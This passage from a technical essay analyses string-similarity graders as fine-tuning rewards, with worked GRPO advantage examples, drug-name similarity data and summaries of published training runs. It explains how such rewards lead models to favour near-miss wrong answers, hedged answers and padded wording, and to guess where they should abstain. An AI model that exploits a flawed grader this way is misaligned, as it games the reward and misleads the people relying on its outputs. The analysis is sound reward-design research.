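| 0.85 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 0.95 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Every wrong answer in the table scores higher than every right one. The lowest wrong answer scores 0.73, and the highest right one scores 0.67. These examples were chosen to be hard. Easier right answers, such as "$1,250,000.00" at 0.87 or "gallstone ileus" at 0.97, would score among or above the wrong ones, so the two ranges would overlap. A threshold of 0.95 rejects every wrong answer in the table, but it makes the grader close to an exact check that still accepts small errors in long strings.

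A cut-off can work when the possible answers are few and spelled very differently. If a field can only contain Boston, Denver or Chicago, the misspelling "Bostn" has an Indel ratio of 0.91 against "Boston", while "Denver" has 0.17, so any cut-off between those values accepts the misspelling and rejects the wrong city. The test would show this if its wrong answers included every other value the field can take.

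### Whether `pass_threshold` changes the reward

The `pass_threshold` of 0.9 on OpenAI's name grader probably has no effect on training and only decides which answers a report labels as passes.

The best evidence is in OpenAI's own programming reference. Its fine-tuning section lists five fields for a text-similarity grader: the measure, the input, the reference, a name and a type. None of these sets a threshold, but the text-similarity criterion in the Evals API, OpenAI's service for testing models without training them, does have one. OpenAI's Ruby library has the same division. RubyDoc.info's *OpenAI::Models::EvalListResponse::TestingCriterion::EvalGraderTextSimilarity* shows that the evaluation version has all the fields of the plain grader and adds only `pass_threshold`.

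A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI eval API*, fits this reading. A user complained that an evaluation marked every answer as passing, even those with a similarity below 0.5. The user had called the setting `passing_grade`. Someone replied that the correct name is `pass_threshold`, and that this setting should produce the true-or-false result.

A threshold that changed the reward would contradict the range of scores OpenAI gives for the name-and-email example. The confusion is understandable, though, because OpenAI includes the setting in its general guide to graders and Microsoft includes it in its RFT documentation.

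Neither company plainly states whether the threshold affects the reward, but a customer can find out by submitting "John Roe" with the right email address. A reward of 0.94 means the threshold doesn't affect the reward, and 0.50 means the name score became zero. Even a working threshold would accept a longer wrong name, such as "Christopher Andersen" for "Christopher Anderson", which scores 0.95.

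### Drug names, where similarity is a warning

Drug regulators measure the similarity of names for the opposite reason. When a company proposes a brand name, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares it with existing names using software called Phonetic and Orthographic Computer Analysis, or POCA. The program scores how alike two names look and how alike they sound, and averages the two into a combined score from 0 to 100. The FDA's guidance on brand names sorts pairs into three groups:

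| Combined score | Category |
|---|---|
| 70 or more | Highly similar |
| 55 to 69 | Moderately similar |
| 54 or less | Low similarity |

The agency searches for matches scoring 55 or higher. It expects highly similar names to cause more mix-ups, and in its experience with marketed drugs, a difference in strength or dose often doesn't prevent them. It looks more closely at moderately similar pairs, especially if they share their first letters or come in overlapping doses.

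Karet (2023), in *Linguistic Analysis of Generic-Generic Drug Name Pairs Prone to Wrong-Drug Errors*, ran POCA on 95 pairs of generic names from official lists of drugs that people have confused. The average score was 69.5, and 94 percent of the pairs scored at least 55. Here are five of them, with the two basic string measures added:

| Pair | POCA | Levenshtein | Indel |
|---|---|---|---|
| pentobarbital, phenobarbital | 89 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
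| cycloserine, cyclosporine | 88 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| prednisolone, prednisone | 85 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| vinblastine, vincristine | 80 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| metformin, metronidazole | 46 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

A similarity grader would give a model more than 80 percent of full marks for writing "cycloserine" in place of "cyclosporine", or the reverse. Cycloserine is an antibiotic for tuberculosis, and cyclosporine suppresses the immune system after a transplant. The programme that assigns generic drug names in the United States usually rejects a proposed name that scores 80 or more for similarity to an existing one.

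POCA and RapidFuzz scores aren't interchangeable because POCA also compares sounds, so its cut-offs don't carry over to RapidFuzz. Similarity also doesn't explain every mix-up. Karet's list includes metformin and metronidazole, which score 46, and morphine and hydromorphone, which score 56 and whose confusion has killed patients. Karet also started from names already known to cause trouble, with no comparison group of harmless pairs, so the average of 69.5 doesn't measure how much similarity raises the risk. The lists are still useful for building a grader because they supply realistic wrong answers for any task involving medicines, including some with low scores that a person looking for similar spellings would miss.

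### ANLS and the case for forgiving misread text

Researchers who test how well models read documents have used a thresholded similarity score for years, and they had a sensible reason. Biten and colleagues (2019), in *Scene Text Visual Question Answering*, built a set of 31,791 questions whose answers appear as text in photographs, such as the name on a shop sign. Systems of the time often found the right sign and then misread a letter. An exact check would give them nothing, the same as for choosing the wrong sign. The paper therefore introduced average normalized Levenshtein similarity (ANLS). With d as the Levenshtein distance divided by the longer length, each answer gets

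s = 1 − d if d < 0.5, and s = 0 otherwise

If a question has several accepted answers, only the best match counts. ANLS is the average score over all questions. The cut-off is based on a guess that an answer with half its characters wrong is probably a different piece of text, while a smaller error is probably a misreading. In one of the paper's examples, a system answers "kin" for a sign that reads "kia" and gets 0.67.

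That makes sense for a photograph of a sign, where the right answer is usually one particular string. On the eight rows above, the same rule leaves every wrong answer's score unchanged and reduces seven of the eight right answers to zero, with only "(3.5)" keeping its 0.60. The cut-off removes credit for answers that differ a lot from the reference, but for dates, amounts and diagnoses the problem is wrong answers that differ only slightly.

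In the original ANLS results, Biten and colleagues report that the measure generally tracked exact accuracy, but on the easiest of their three tasks it favored a system with fewer exact answers. A simple program that ignored the question and returned the text it had read most confidently scored 0.145 on ANLS, with 8.9 percent of its answers exactly right. A system that used the question scored 0.135, with 10.5 percent exactly right. Biten and colleagues attribute the difference to correct but slightly misread answers, which they designed ANLS to credit.

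Later criticism concentrates on numbers. In *Where is this coming from?*, Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025) discuss a question about infant formula with the reference answer "up to 12 milligrams". They calculate a score of 0.58 for the correct answer "up to 12 mgs" (it should be 0.63) and 0.95 for "up to 1z milligrams", which garbles the only number. They also say that "26" earns 0.5 against a reference of "12" because the two share a digit, but that is the Indel ratio. The Levenshtein similarity and ANLS are both zero.

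Their proposed replacement scores words by similarity but requires numbers to match. If an answer contains both, it scores them separately and combines the scores with a harmonic mean, so a wrong number makes the combined score zero. This handles "1z", but the rule would need changes before a customer used it in a grader. To allow for different ways of writing percentages and financial figures, it also accepts numbers that differ by a factor of 100, a thousand, a million or a billion, so a contract total of $1,250 would match $1,250,000. It would also still score the unit in "5 mcg" by similarity.

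Conversely, right answers in an unexpected format can still score low. Peer and colleagues (2024) extended the measure to lists and other structured outputs in *ANLS*, but they acknowledge that two formats with the same meaning can produce a large error.

Several benchmarks now restrict ANLS to text where a misspelling is plausible. *MMLongBench* (2025) and *EMemBench* (2026) both require exact matches for dates, phone numbers, email addresses and filenames. *XL-DocBench* (2026) decides accuracy with rules for each type of answer and reports ANLS only as a secondary measure. *ExtractBench* (2026), which tests data extraction from business documents, allows no tolerance for numbers and uses fuzzy matching on only two free-text fields, to keep its results comparable with another benchmark. *Keep Images in Sight* (2026), a paper on models that read long documents, warns that a higher ANLS score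 on a question doesn't necessarily mean the answer is exact.

Numeric tolerance needs the same testing as string similarity. *Describe Anything Model for Visual Question Answering on Text-rich Images* (2025) describes a scoring rule for chart questions that accepts numbers within 5 percent of the reference but requires years to match exactly. Without that exception, any year from 1923 to 2125 would be accepted when the reference is 2024. The 5 percent tolerance is reasonable for someone estimating the height of a bar, but for the contract total it would reject $1,350,000 and give full marks to $1,260,000.

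## What a model learns when similarity is the reward

If a grader scores a wrong answer above a right one, each update trains the model toward the wrong answer. Suppose a model must find the total on an invoice, and the reference answer is a full sentence: "The total amount due on the invoice is $4,310.00." The reference has 49 characters. The same sentence with $4,810.00 has one wrong character and an Indel ratio of 0.98. The bare answer "$4,310.00" is right, but it shares only nine characters with the reference, so its ratio is 2 × 9 / (49 + 9), or 0.31.

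The scores and advantages in these examples are calculated from the formulas, not measured in trained models. They show which answers an update favours, but not how far real training would shift a model towards those answers.

### Wording over correctness

Suppose the model samples four answers, and compare the similarity reward with a check that looks only at the amount:

| Answer | Similarity reward | Advantage | Amount check | Advantage |
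|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence, $4,310.00 (right) | 1.00 | +0.62 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Full sentence, $4,810.00 | 0.98 | +0.55 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Full sentence, $4,370.00 | 0.98 | +0.55 | 0 | −1.00 |
| $4,310.00 (right) | 0.31 | −1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |

The similarity reward raises the probability of both wrong totals almost as much as that of the perfect answer, and it makes the bare right answer much less likely. The update mainly teaches the model to write the full sentence.

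GRPO's original formula can make this worse for short answers because it divides each answer's contribution by its length in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a short answer with a negative advantage gets a stronger penalty per token than a long one. In the invoice group, the penalized answer is short and right, so it gets a stronger penalty per token than a longer answer would. The effect is smaller for a model that reasons at length before answering, because the reasoning counts towards the length too.

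The model never sees the reference sentence, but it can still learn it, because each update makes the samples closest to it more common and the next samples start from there. Here are the Indel ratios for four wordings, from the shortest to the reference itself:

| Wording | With $4,310.00 | With $4,810.00 |
|---|---|---|
| The amount alone | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| The total is … | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| The total amount due is … | 0.82 | 0.80 |
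| The total amount due on the invoice is … | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Each step down the table adds between 0.18 and 0.33 to the score, while getting the amount right adds only 0.02 or 0.03. If all the reference answers follow one template, the phrase is the same for every invoice in the dataset, so the training updates towards it accumulate across prompts. The amounts differ, and the only general way to get them right is to read each invoice correctly. A model can learn a fixed sentence from similarity scores. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to produce a film quotation from Levenshtein scores.

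The model learns the length of the reference in the same way. If an answer consists of m characters that all appear in order in the 49-character reference, its Indel ratio is 2m / (m + 49), which rises until m reaches 49. After that, extra text only increases the denominator. If the model writes the reference sentence exactly and then adds 49 characters of explanation, the score falls to 98/147, or 0.67, well below the 0.98 for an answer of the right length with a wrong total.

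### When the answers share their wording

Suppose that later in training, all four answers use the reference sentence. One has the right amount and three have a wrong digit, so the rewards are 1.00, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.98. The advantages are +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each of the others, the same as a pass/fail check would give.

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes the level and scale of the rewards. If a group contains only two different rewards, and every right answer gets the higher one, a gap of 0.02 between them trains the model as effectively as a gap of 1.

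That is a serious argument for similarity rewards. If it is right, a model might learn the template first and then, once its wording stops varying, learn to read the amounts almost as if it were trained with an exact check. This could even help a model that rarely gets the right amount in the right format at the start.

But the wording has to become nearly identical, because the formula magnifies any small difference. If all four answers have the right amount and one omits the final full stop, that answer scores 0.99 and gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a wrong total would get in an otherwise perfect group. Omitting "The" at the start lowers a right answer's score by 0.04, twice as much as a wrong digit does.

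So the important quantity is the share of the reward's variation within a group that comes from correctness. Write A for the advantages under the similarity reward and C for the advantages under an exact check on the amount. In a group of G answers that contains both right and wrong ones,

ρ = (1/G) Σ A·C

is the correlation between reward and correctness. Its square is the share of the variation that correctness accounts for, and its sign shows whether right answers tend to score higher or lower than wrong ones. The squared advantages in a group always add up to G, so whatever correctness doesn't account for goes to something else, such as wording.

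When all four answers share their wording, ρ is 1. In the first invoice group it is −0.55, so correctness accounts for about 31 percent of the variation, and correct answers tend to score lower. In the contract example, where the model returned bare amounts, ρ is +0.66. Asking for a bare amount in a fixed format is therefore an improvement, even if the grader stays the same.

When every answer in a group is wrong, correctness can't explain any of the differences in reward. *EFRame* (2025), a paper on a training method for reasoning models, describes the same problem in rewards that combine accuracy with side signals such as length. If the answers are all right or all wrong, only the side signal separates them, and a wrong answer can be favored for being shorter. For this reason, EFRame used pass/fail rewards wherever it could. A similarity score has the side signal built in, so a customer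 can't remove it by changing a weight.

### Without the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", which skips the division by the standard deviation and uses only the reward minus the group mean. They object that dividing gives extra weight to questions where the rewards barely vary, such as those the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. A related method compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that this gives the same advantages as Dr. GRPO apart from a constant factor.

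Within a group, dropping the division changes nothing about which answers gain. The wrong invoice totals still become more likely and the bare right answer still becomes less likely. What changes is how much each group counts:

| Group | Rewards | Advantages with division | Advantages without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording and amount differ | 1.00, 0.98, 0.98, 0.31 | +0.62, +0.55, +0.55, −1.73 | +0.18, +0.16, +0.16, −0.51 |
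| Only the amount differs | 1.00, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 | +1.73, then −0.58 three times | +0.015, then −0.005 three times |
| Only a full stop differs | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.99 | +0.58 three times, then −1.73 | +0.003 three times, then −0.008 |
| Pass/fail check, one right | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, then −0.58 three times | +0.75, then −0.25 three times |

Missing full stops now have almost no effect, which is good. But the effect of the group that teaches the model to read the amount also shrinks, to 1/49 of what it would be with a pass/fail check. The group dominated by wording now counts about 33 times as much. The argument that a gap of 0.02 works as well as a gap of 1 depends entirely on the division.

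The choice matters much less for pass/fail rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation as √(k(G − k)) / G when k of the G answers are right. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation ranges only from 0.33 to 0.50.

Experiments with other kinds of reward give mixed results on whether to divide by the standard deviation of the scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats a reward as true quality plus noise, and argues that the division magnifies the noise when the scores are close together. With scores from a learned reward model, dropping the division raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers, from 57.0 to 61.2 percent. With pass/fail rewards on mathematics, it made little difference. *RAGEN-2*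 (2026) supports the noise argument by proving that a lower bound on the random error in the update grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, arguing that it works as an adaptive step size. *GDPO* (2026) reports the effect of dropping it when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Average accuracy was about the same, at 29 percent without the division and 30 percent with it, but the share of answers in the correct format fell from 76 percent to zero.

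None of these experiments used string similarity. With a similarity grader, a small gap between two scores may come from a wrong digit or a stray full stop, and rescaling the scores can't distinguish the two.

### Hedged answers

A similarity reward can also favour an answer that is never right. Suppose a model reads three-digit codes from poor scans, and one kind of smudge is equally likely to hide 129, 183 or 723. Each scan has one reference answer, but the model can't tell the three cases apart, so what it learns depends on the average reward over many such scans.

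If the model answers "129", it earns 1.00 a third of the time and 0.33 otherwise, since 129 shares one digit with each of the other codes. Its average reward is 0.56. If it answers "123", it gets two of the three digits right whichever code is correct, so it always earns 0.67.

The advantages also favor "123". In a group that contains "123" and each of the three candidates once, "123" gets +0.30 every time. Each candidate gets +1.51 when it is right and −0.90 when it is wrong, for an average of −0.10. With an exact check, "123" would get −0.58 every time and each candidate would average +0.19.

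The reward can favour the wrong answer even when one candidate is clearly the likeliest. Say a date of incorporation is hard to read, and the year is 2019 with a probability of 40 percent, 2021 with 30 percent or 2022 with 30 percent. On Levenshtein similarity, "2019" earns

0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.70

while "2021" earns

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.725

"2022" also scores 0.725. "2021" and "2022" differ by only one digit, so each gets partial credit when the other is right. "2029" scores 0.75, more than any of the three possible years, although it is never correct. The Indel ratio gives different numbers but still scores "2021" higher than "2019", at 0.825 to 0.775.

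Average rewards don't fully determine which answer training favours, because dividing by the standard deviation scales each group differently. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found that this scaling can push models that predict chance outcomes towards overconfidence. In this example, the similarity reward still discourages the most likely year, "2019". In a group with one answer for each of the three candidates, "2019" has an average advantage of −0.17, and the other two have +0.08 each. With an exact check, the average advantage is +0.14 for "2019" and −0.07 for each of the others.

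#### Minimum Bayes risk

Researchers in speech recognition and translation have known about this effect for decades and have usually found it useful. Their method, called minimum Bayes risk, chooses the output with the lowest expected error, given the probability of each possible correct output. *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (Kumar and Byrne, 2004) brought the idea to translation. According to *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019), Kumar and Byrne's system produced a list of likely translations and reordered them by their BLEU scores against one another.

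In formula form, with s as the similarity measure and p(y′) as the probability that y′ is correct, the method picks

y* = argmax over y of Σ p(y′) · s(y, y′)

With exact match as the similarity measure, the sum is the probability that y is correct, so the best choice is the most likely answer. *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) notes that the method then amounts to majority voting among samples. With a graded measure, the best choice is the answer that is most similar, on average, to all the possible answers.

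Fine-tuning with a similarity reward optimizes the same quantity, but uses real reference answers instead of the model's own estimate of what might be correct. A customer who wants the most probable total should therefore reward exact matches, while one who wants the smallest expected number of wrong characters should reward similarity.

Sometimes the second goal is the right one. In *Finding consensus in speech recognition*, Mangu, Brill and Stolcke give an example in which a speaker said "I'm doing fine". The recognizer's most likely sentence, with a probability of 0.16, was "I do inside", which gets every word wrong. "By doing fine" had a probability of only 0.11 but the highest expected number of correct words, and it has just one error. That makes it clearly better for a transcript that a person will read. But a mostly correct invoice total or year is not useful in this way.

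In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) looked for this kind of fault in COMET, a neural network that predicts human ratings of translations. They drew 100 translations of each sentence and selected the one that COMET scored as most similar to the rest. The selected translation sometimes had the wrong number or name even though most of the samples had it right. In one case, it gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left a band.

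In a manual check, 16.6 percent of the numbers were wrong in translations chosen with one version of COMET, a neural metric, and 7.2 percent with another. The figures were 4.4 percent with BLEU and 4.6 percent with chrF++, which count shared words or characters. The overlap measures did better here, perhaps because a changed digit lowers their scores at least slightly. The experiment selected among finished translations and didn't train a translation model on the scores, but Amrhein and Sennrich warn that reward-based training could lead a model to make the same kinds of errors.

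#### The median string

For Levenshtein distance, the code example is a small case of the median string problem. *Pivot Selection for Median String Problem* (2020) defines the median of a set of strings as the string with the smallest total edit distance to all of them. This string may be outside the set, but if it has to be a member, it is called the set median.

The string "123" is a median of the codes 129, 183 and 723. It is one edit from each, so its total distance is 3. Any two of the codes are two edits apart, so any string's distances to those two add up to at least 2. Adding these sums for all three pairs gives at least 6 and counts each distance twice, so no string can have a total below 3. Each of the codes has a total distance of 4.

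Finding a median string is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. *On Complexity of 1-Center in Various Metrics* (2021) attributes the proof to Colin de la Higuera and Francisco Casacuberta. This difficulty does little to stop a model from hedging on short codes and dates, where a good hedge is easy to find by chance.

Training can only reinforce answers the model samples, which is a better protection. If a model never writes "123" or "2029", it can't learn to prefer them. But even when the model samples only the three candidates, "2021" earns more reward on average than "2019", the most likely year. If training repeats the same scans many times, the model could also memorize their reference answers. It would then stop hedging on those scans, but not on new ones.

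### Abstention

Sometimes the right response is to say that the document doesn't contain the answer, or that the model can't read it. A similarity reward makes this the worst choice. If the reference is just "$4,310.00", "Unknown" scores 0 because it shares no characters with the reference, while a guess of "$7,250.00" scores 0.67 because its dollar sign, comma, decimal point and zeros match. If three of four answers are guesses that score 0.67 and the fourth is "Unknown", each guess gets an advantage of +0.58 and "Unknown" gets −1.73.

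An exact check also favours guessing, but less strongly. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students in an exam that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong or blank one, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. They asked one model for Kalai's birthday in day-month form, if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Those guesses would have earned nothing under an exact check, but at least 0.20 each under a similarity grader, because the hyphen is in the right place.

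*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how pass/fail training affects abstention on short factual questions. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model declined to answer 32.5 percent of the questions before training and none afterwards. Its right answers rose from 23.0 to 37.0 percent, and its wrong answers from 44.5 to 63.0 percent. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which had rarely abstained before training, also stopped abstaining, but its wrong answers fell from 55.3 to 43.7 percent.

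When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, a pass/fail reward scores them all 0, so the group has no effect on the model. Gao and colleagues found that if abstaining earns any more than a wrong answer, each such group pushes the model towards abstaining. These groups were common enough early in training that some models ended up refusing nearly every question. A similarity grader scores wrong answers above abstentions, so by the same reasoning each of these groups should push the model towards guessing, even on questions it has no chance of answering correctly.

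One remedy is to give abstention a reward of its own. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. With a similarity grader, however, a moderate reward isn't enough. If a model has a probability p of being right and a wrong answer earns w, a guess earns on average

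p + (1 − p)·w

A customer who wants the model to abstain when it is less than 50 percent sure has to set the abstention reward equal to the expected reward for guessing at 50 percent confidence. With an exact check, wrong guesses earn 0, so the abstention reward should be 0.50. If wrong guesses earn 0.67, it has to be 0.83, and if they earn 0.89, as "$4,810.00" would, it has to be 0.94. The right setting changes from one question to the next because it depends on how much a wrong answer resembles the reference.

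*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to each question, starting from one minus an estimate of the model's chance of being right. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a model does best under that rule by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below 50 percent. If wrong answers earn 0.67, the threshold drops to 25 percent.

The other remedy is to include unanswerable questions and reward the model for declining them. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that ordinary training on mathematics problems with an exact-match reward could cut refusals by more than 80 percent. One model refused 2 percent of the unanswerable problems in their test. When they replaced 10 percent of the training data with unanswerable problems, it refused 90 percent, and its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems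 fell from 90 to 85 percent.

This can work with a similarity grader too. If the reference for an invoice with no total is "Unknown", that answer earns 1.00 and any dollar amount earns 0. But the prompt has to specify the word, because "Not stated" means the same thing but earns only 0.12.

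## What training runs with similarity rewards have shown

In published experiments, similarity rewards have helped most when the model could almost never produce an exact match at the start. With them, a small model learned a sentence that it mostly failed to learn from a pass/fail reward, and a large model got better at fixing bugs. But training with one similarity reward stagnated on medical answers, and models trained with other lenient graders learned to pad their answers. Few of the runs involved totals, dates or doses, so their relevance to those tasks depends on what each run rewarded and how it measured success.

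### Teaching a model one sentence

Clay and colleagues tried to train several models to write "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". Because this was the only target, they could sample each model 10,000 times and count how often it wrote the sentence before and after training.

The experiment compared two rewards. The pass/fail reward gave 1 for an output that contained the target sentence, with a deduction for extra text that never took the reward below 0.5. The similarity reward was the Levenshtein similarity between the output and the target, which has 68 characters and no punctuation. A model that had learned the line from the film might write it with a capital letter, a comma, an apostrophe and a full stop. That output would be four edits from the target, so it would score 0.94 on similarity and 0 on the pass/fail test.

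| Model | Before training | After pass/fail reward | After Levenshtein reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2-7B didn't need partial credit because it wrote the sentence about once in 28 tries, which was often enough for it to learn from the pass/fail reward. The two smaller models did much better with the similarity reward, although Qwen2-1.5B still failed most of the time.

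Qwen3-8B never wrote the sentence in 10,000 samples, and training with either reward didn't change that. Clay and colleagues attribute this to the sentence's starting probability of zero. That fully explains why the pass/fail reward failed, but not why the Levenshtein reward did, since it gives some credit to any output that shares characters with the target. Perhaps the differences in score between unrelated sentences mostly reflect their length and common letters, so raising the score doesn't bring the model any closer to the quotation. The result limits the paper's conclusion that dense rewards can teach a model things it almost never does, because a similarity reward worked when the starting probability was 0.48 percent but not when it was zero.

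After training with the similarity reward, Qwen3-1.7B still failed to match the sentence exactly about half the time. Its average reward rose to roughly 0.5 during training. If the training samples resembled the later test samples, exact matches account for nearly all of that average, so the other outputs must have scored very low and were probably wrong by more than a letter or two.

Clay and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on versions of each model that they had first taught the sentence. The taught Qwen3-1.7B wrote it 14 percent of the time before reinforcement learning and 98.7 percent after training with the pass/fail reward. With the Levenshtein reward, it matched the sentence less often than with the pass/fail reward. Clay and colleagues think this is probably because Levenshtein distance puts too little pressure on the model to be exact, which is plausible, since one wrong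 letter lowers the reward by only 0.015. However, the taught Qwen3-8B reached 100 percent with either reward, and the taught versions of the other two models also did well with both, so the evidence for a loss of exactness comes from one small model and one sentence.

### Credit for correct steps

The same paper contains a much more successful kind of partial credit. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a competition problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy

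12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so the solutions lie on two lines. One line has 51 solutions and the other has 67. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117. Counting (0, 0) twice gives 118.

A pass/fail reward gave credit only for the answer 117. The alternative used a 32-billion-parameter judge model to check the reasoning for five steps. The steps earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, for a total of 0.60, and the right answer earned 1.00. Clay and colleagues made the later steps worth more because they worried that with equal credit, a model might get a decent reward for three steps and no longer attempt the answer.

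Before training, the model solved the problem in 3.9 percent of attempts. The pass/fail reward raised this to 10.2 percent, and credit for steps raised it to 92.2 percent.

The step reward also gave 0.60 to the answer 118. A Levenshtein grader would give 118 almost the same score, 0.67, since two of its three digits match. But it would also give 0.67 to 127 and 917, which aren't evidence the model did anything right. Clay and colleagues could give credit for 118 because they knew which mistake produces it.

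Even this carefully designed reward could rise without any improvement in accuracy. Earlier training had suppressed the correct answer in one version of the model. Under the step reward, that version's average score climbed to about 0.6 while it solved the problem 0 percent of the time, so a customer watching only the reward curve would have seen steady progress. Without the right answer, the reward gives at most 0.60, either for completing all five steps or for answering 118. Clay and colleagues interpret the rise as the model relearning the steps.

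The experiment used only one problem, and its designers built the judge's checklist around the known solution. A model trained on a single problem can also memorize the answer, 117. The result supports rewarding real progress, but writing a checklist for every contract in a dataset would be far more work than calling a string function.

### Code patches

The strongest evidence for similarity rewards comes from software repair. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on bug reports from GitHub. Each prompt contained a report and the full contents of the relevant files. The model wrote an edit, and the reward was its `difflib` similarity to the patch that the project's developers had accepted. A badly formatted edit received a reward of −1. Training ran for 1,600 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 answers per problem.

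They then trained a second model in the same way, except that a correctly formatted patch earned 1 if it exactly matched the developers' patch and 0 otherwise. Its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training. The two models formatted their edits correctly about equally often, but the one trained with the similarity reward fixed more bugs.

Wei and colleagues measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. A fix counts only if the repaired program passes the project's tests, so a patch can't succeed just by resembling the developers' version. This makes the result more convincing than a rise in the training reward would be.

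The comparison with the original model needs more care:

| Model | Correctly formatted edits | Issues fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, one attempt | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| After training on similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the rise from 5.4 to 34.8 percent came from learning the format. Among correctly formatted edits, the original model fixed about 44 percent and the trained one about 36 percent, though the original may have gotten the format right mainly on easier issues. The 5.2-point gain over supervised fine-tuning is more informative, because the two fine-tuned models formatted their edits about equally well.

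A similarity score is a crude measure of a patch. If a 400-character patch contains `<=` where the correct one has `<`, it still scores about 0.999, even though the program may fail. Similarity probably helped because most differences between sampled patches were much larger than one character. Some patches would change the wrong function or leave out half the repair, and these would usually look less like the developers' version.

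The pass/fail reward in this experiment was also an unusually poor check. Two working patches can differ only in their variable names or the order of a condition, and an exact text comparison rejects one of them. Running the project's tests would be a better check, but Wei and colleagues avoided it because of the computing resources it takes and because many projects lack a ready environment. Their experiment therefore showed that similarity beats exact text matching when a correct answer can be written in many ways, but they didn't compare similarity with a check that accepts all of those ways. Such a check is much easier to write for a contract total than for a patch.

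They acknowledge another drawback, which is that the reward may discourage the model from exploring different fixes that work just as well.

### Comparing text or meaning

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) compared lexical and semantic similarity as rewards on the same sort of task, starting from a 14-billion-parameter model. Lexical similarity measured how closely the text of the generated patch matched the developers' patch. For semantic similarity, they asked a 72-billion-parameter model whether the two patches were alike in meaning and used the probability it assigned to "YES" as the reward.

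For each kind of similarity, they also tried setting every reward below 0.5 to zero, the same cut-off that ANLS uses for misread text. The trained models made four attempts at each issue in two settings, one where the prompt contained the files that needed fixing and one where it contained the four most likely files from an automatic search.

| Reward | Correct files: average | Correct files: any of four attempts | Search results: average | Search results: any of four attempts |
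|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 41.7% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 54.4% |
| Lexical | 42.6% | 57.0% | 41.2% | 54.0% |
| Lexical, zero below 0.5 | 42.8% | 58.0% | 41.6% | 55.2% |
| Semantic | 43.0% | 58.6% | 42.3% | 56.4% |
| Semantic, zero below 0.5 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 42.1% | 56.8% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that lexical similarity below 0.5 is an unreliable guide for training, but that semantic similarity is useful even when low. Both conclusions are reasonable. Two patches with little text in common may fix the bug in different ways, or one may have nothing to do with it, and comparing their text can't distinguish these cases.

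The differences are very small, however. With 500 issues and four attempts at each, the cut-off's improvement from 42.6 to 42.8 percent means four more successes in 2,000 attempts. The largest difference in average success between the plain lexical and semantic rewards is 1.1 points, in the setting with search results. Changing the maximum prompt length in another of the paper's experiments moved the averages by slightly more than that. The table gives some support for comparing meaning instead of text, but only weak evidence for any particular cut-off.

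The experiment also had no pass/fail condition. The starting model could already fix about 40 percent of the issues, so it might have learned from a reward based on tests, or even without any partial credit.

### Word overlap in short answers

Search agents provide evidence closer to the tasks in which a customer expects a name or a short phrase. Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to look things up in Wikipedia and answer questions that require several facts. They compared three rewards:

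- an exact match, after standard clean-up of the text;
- token F1, which measures how many words the answer and reference share;
- token F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a well-formed answer that shares no words with the reference.

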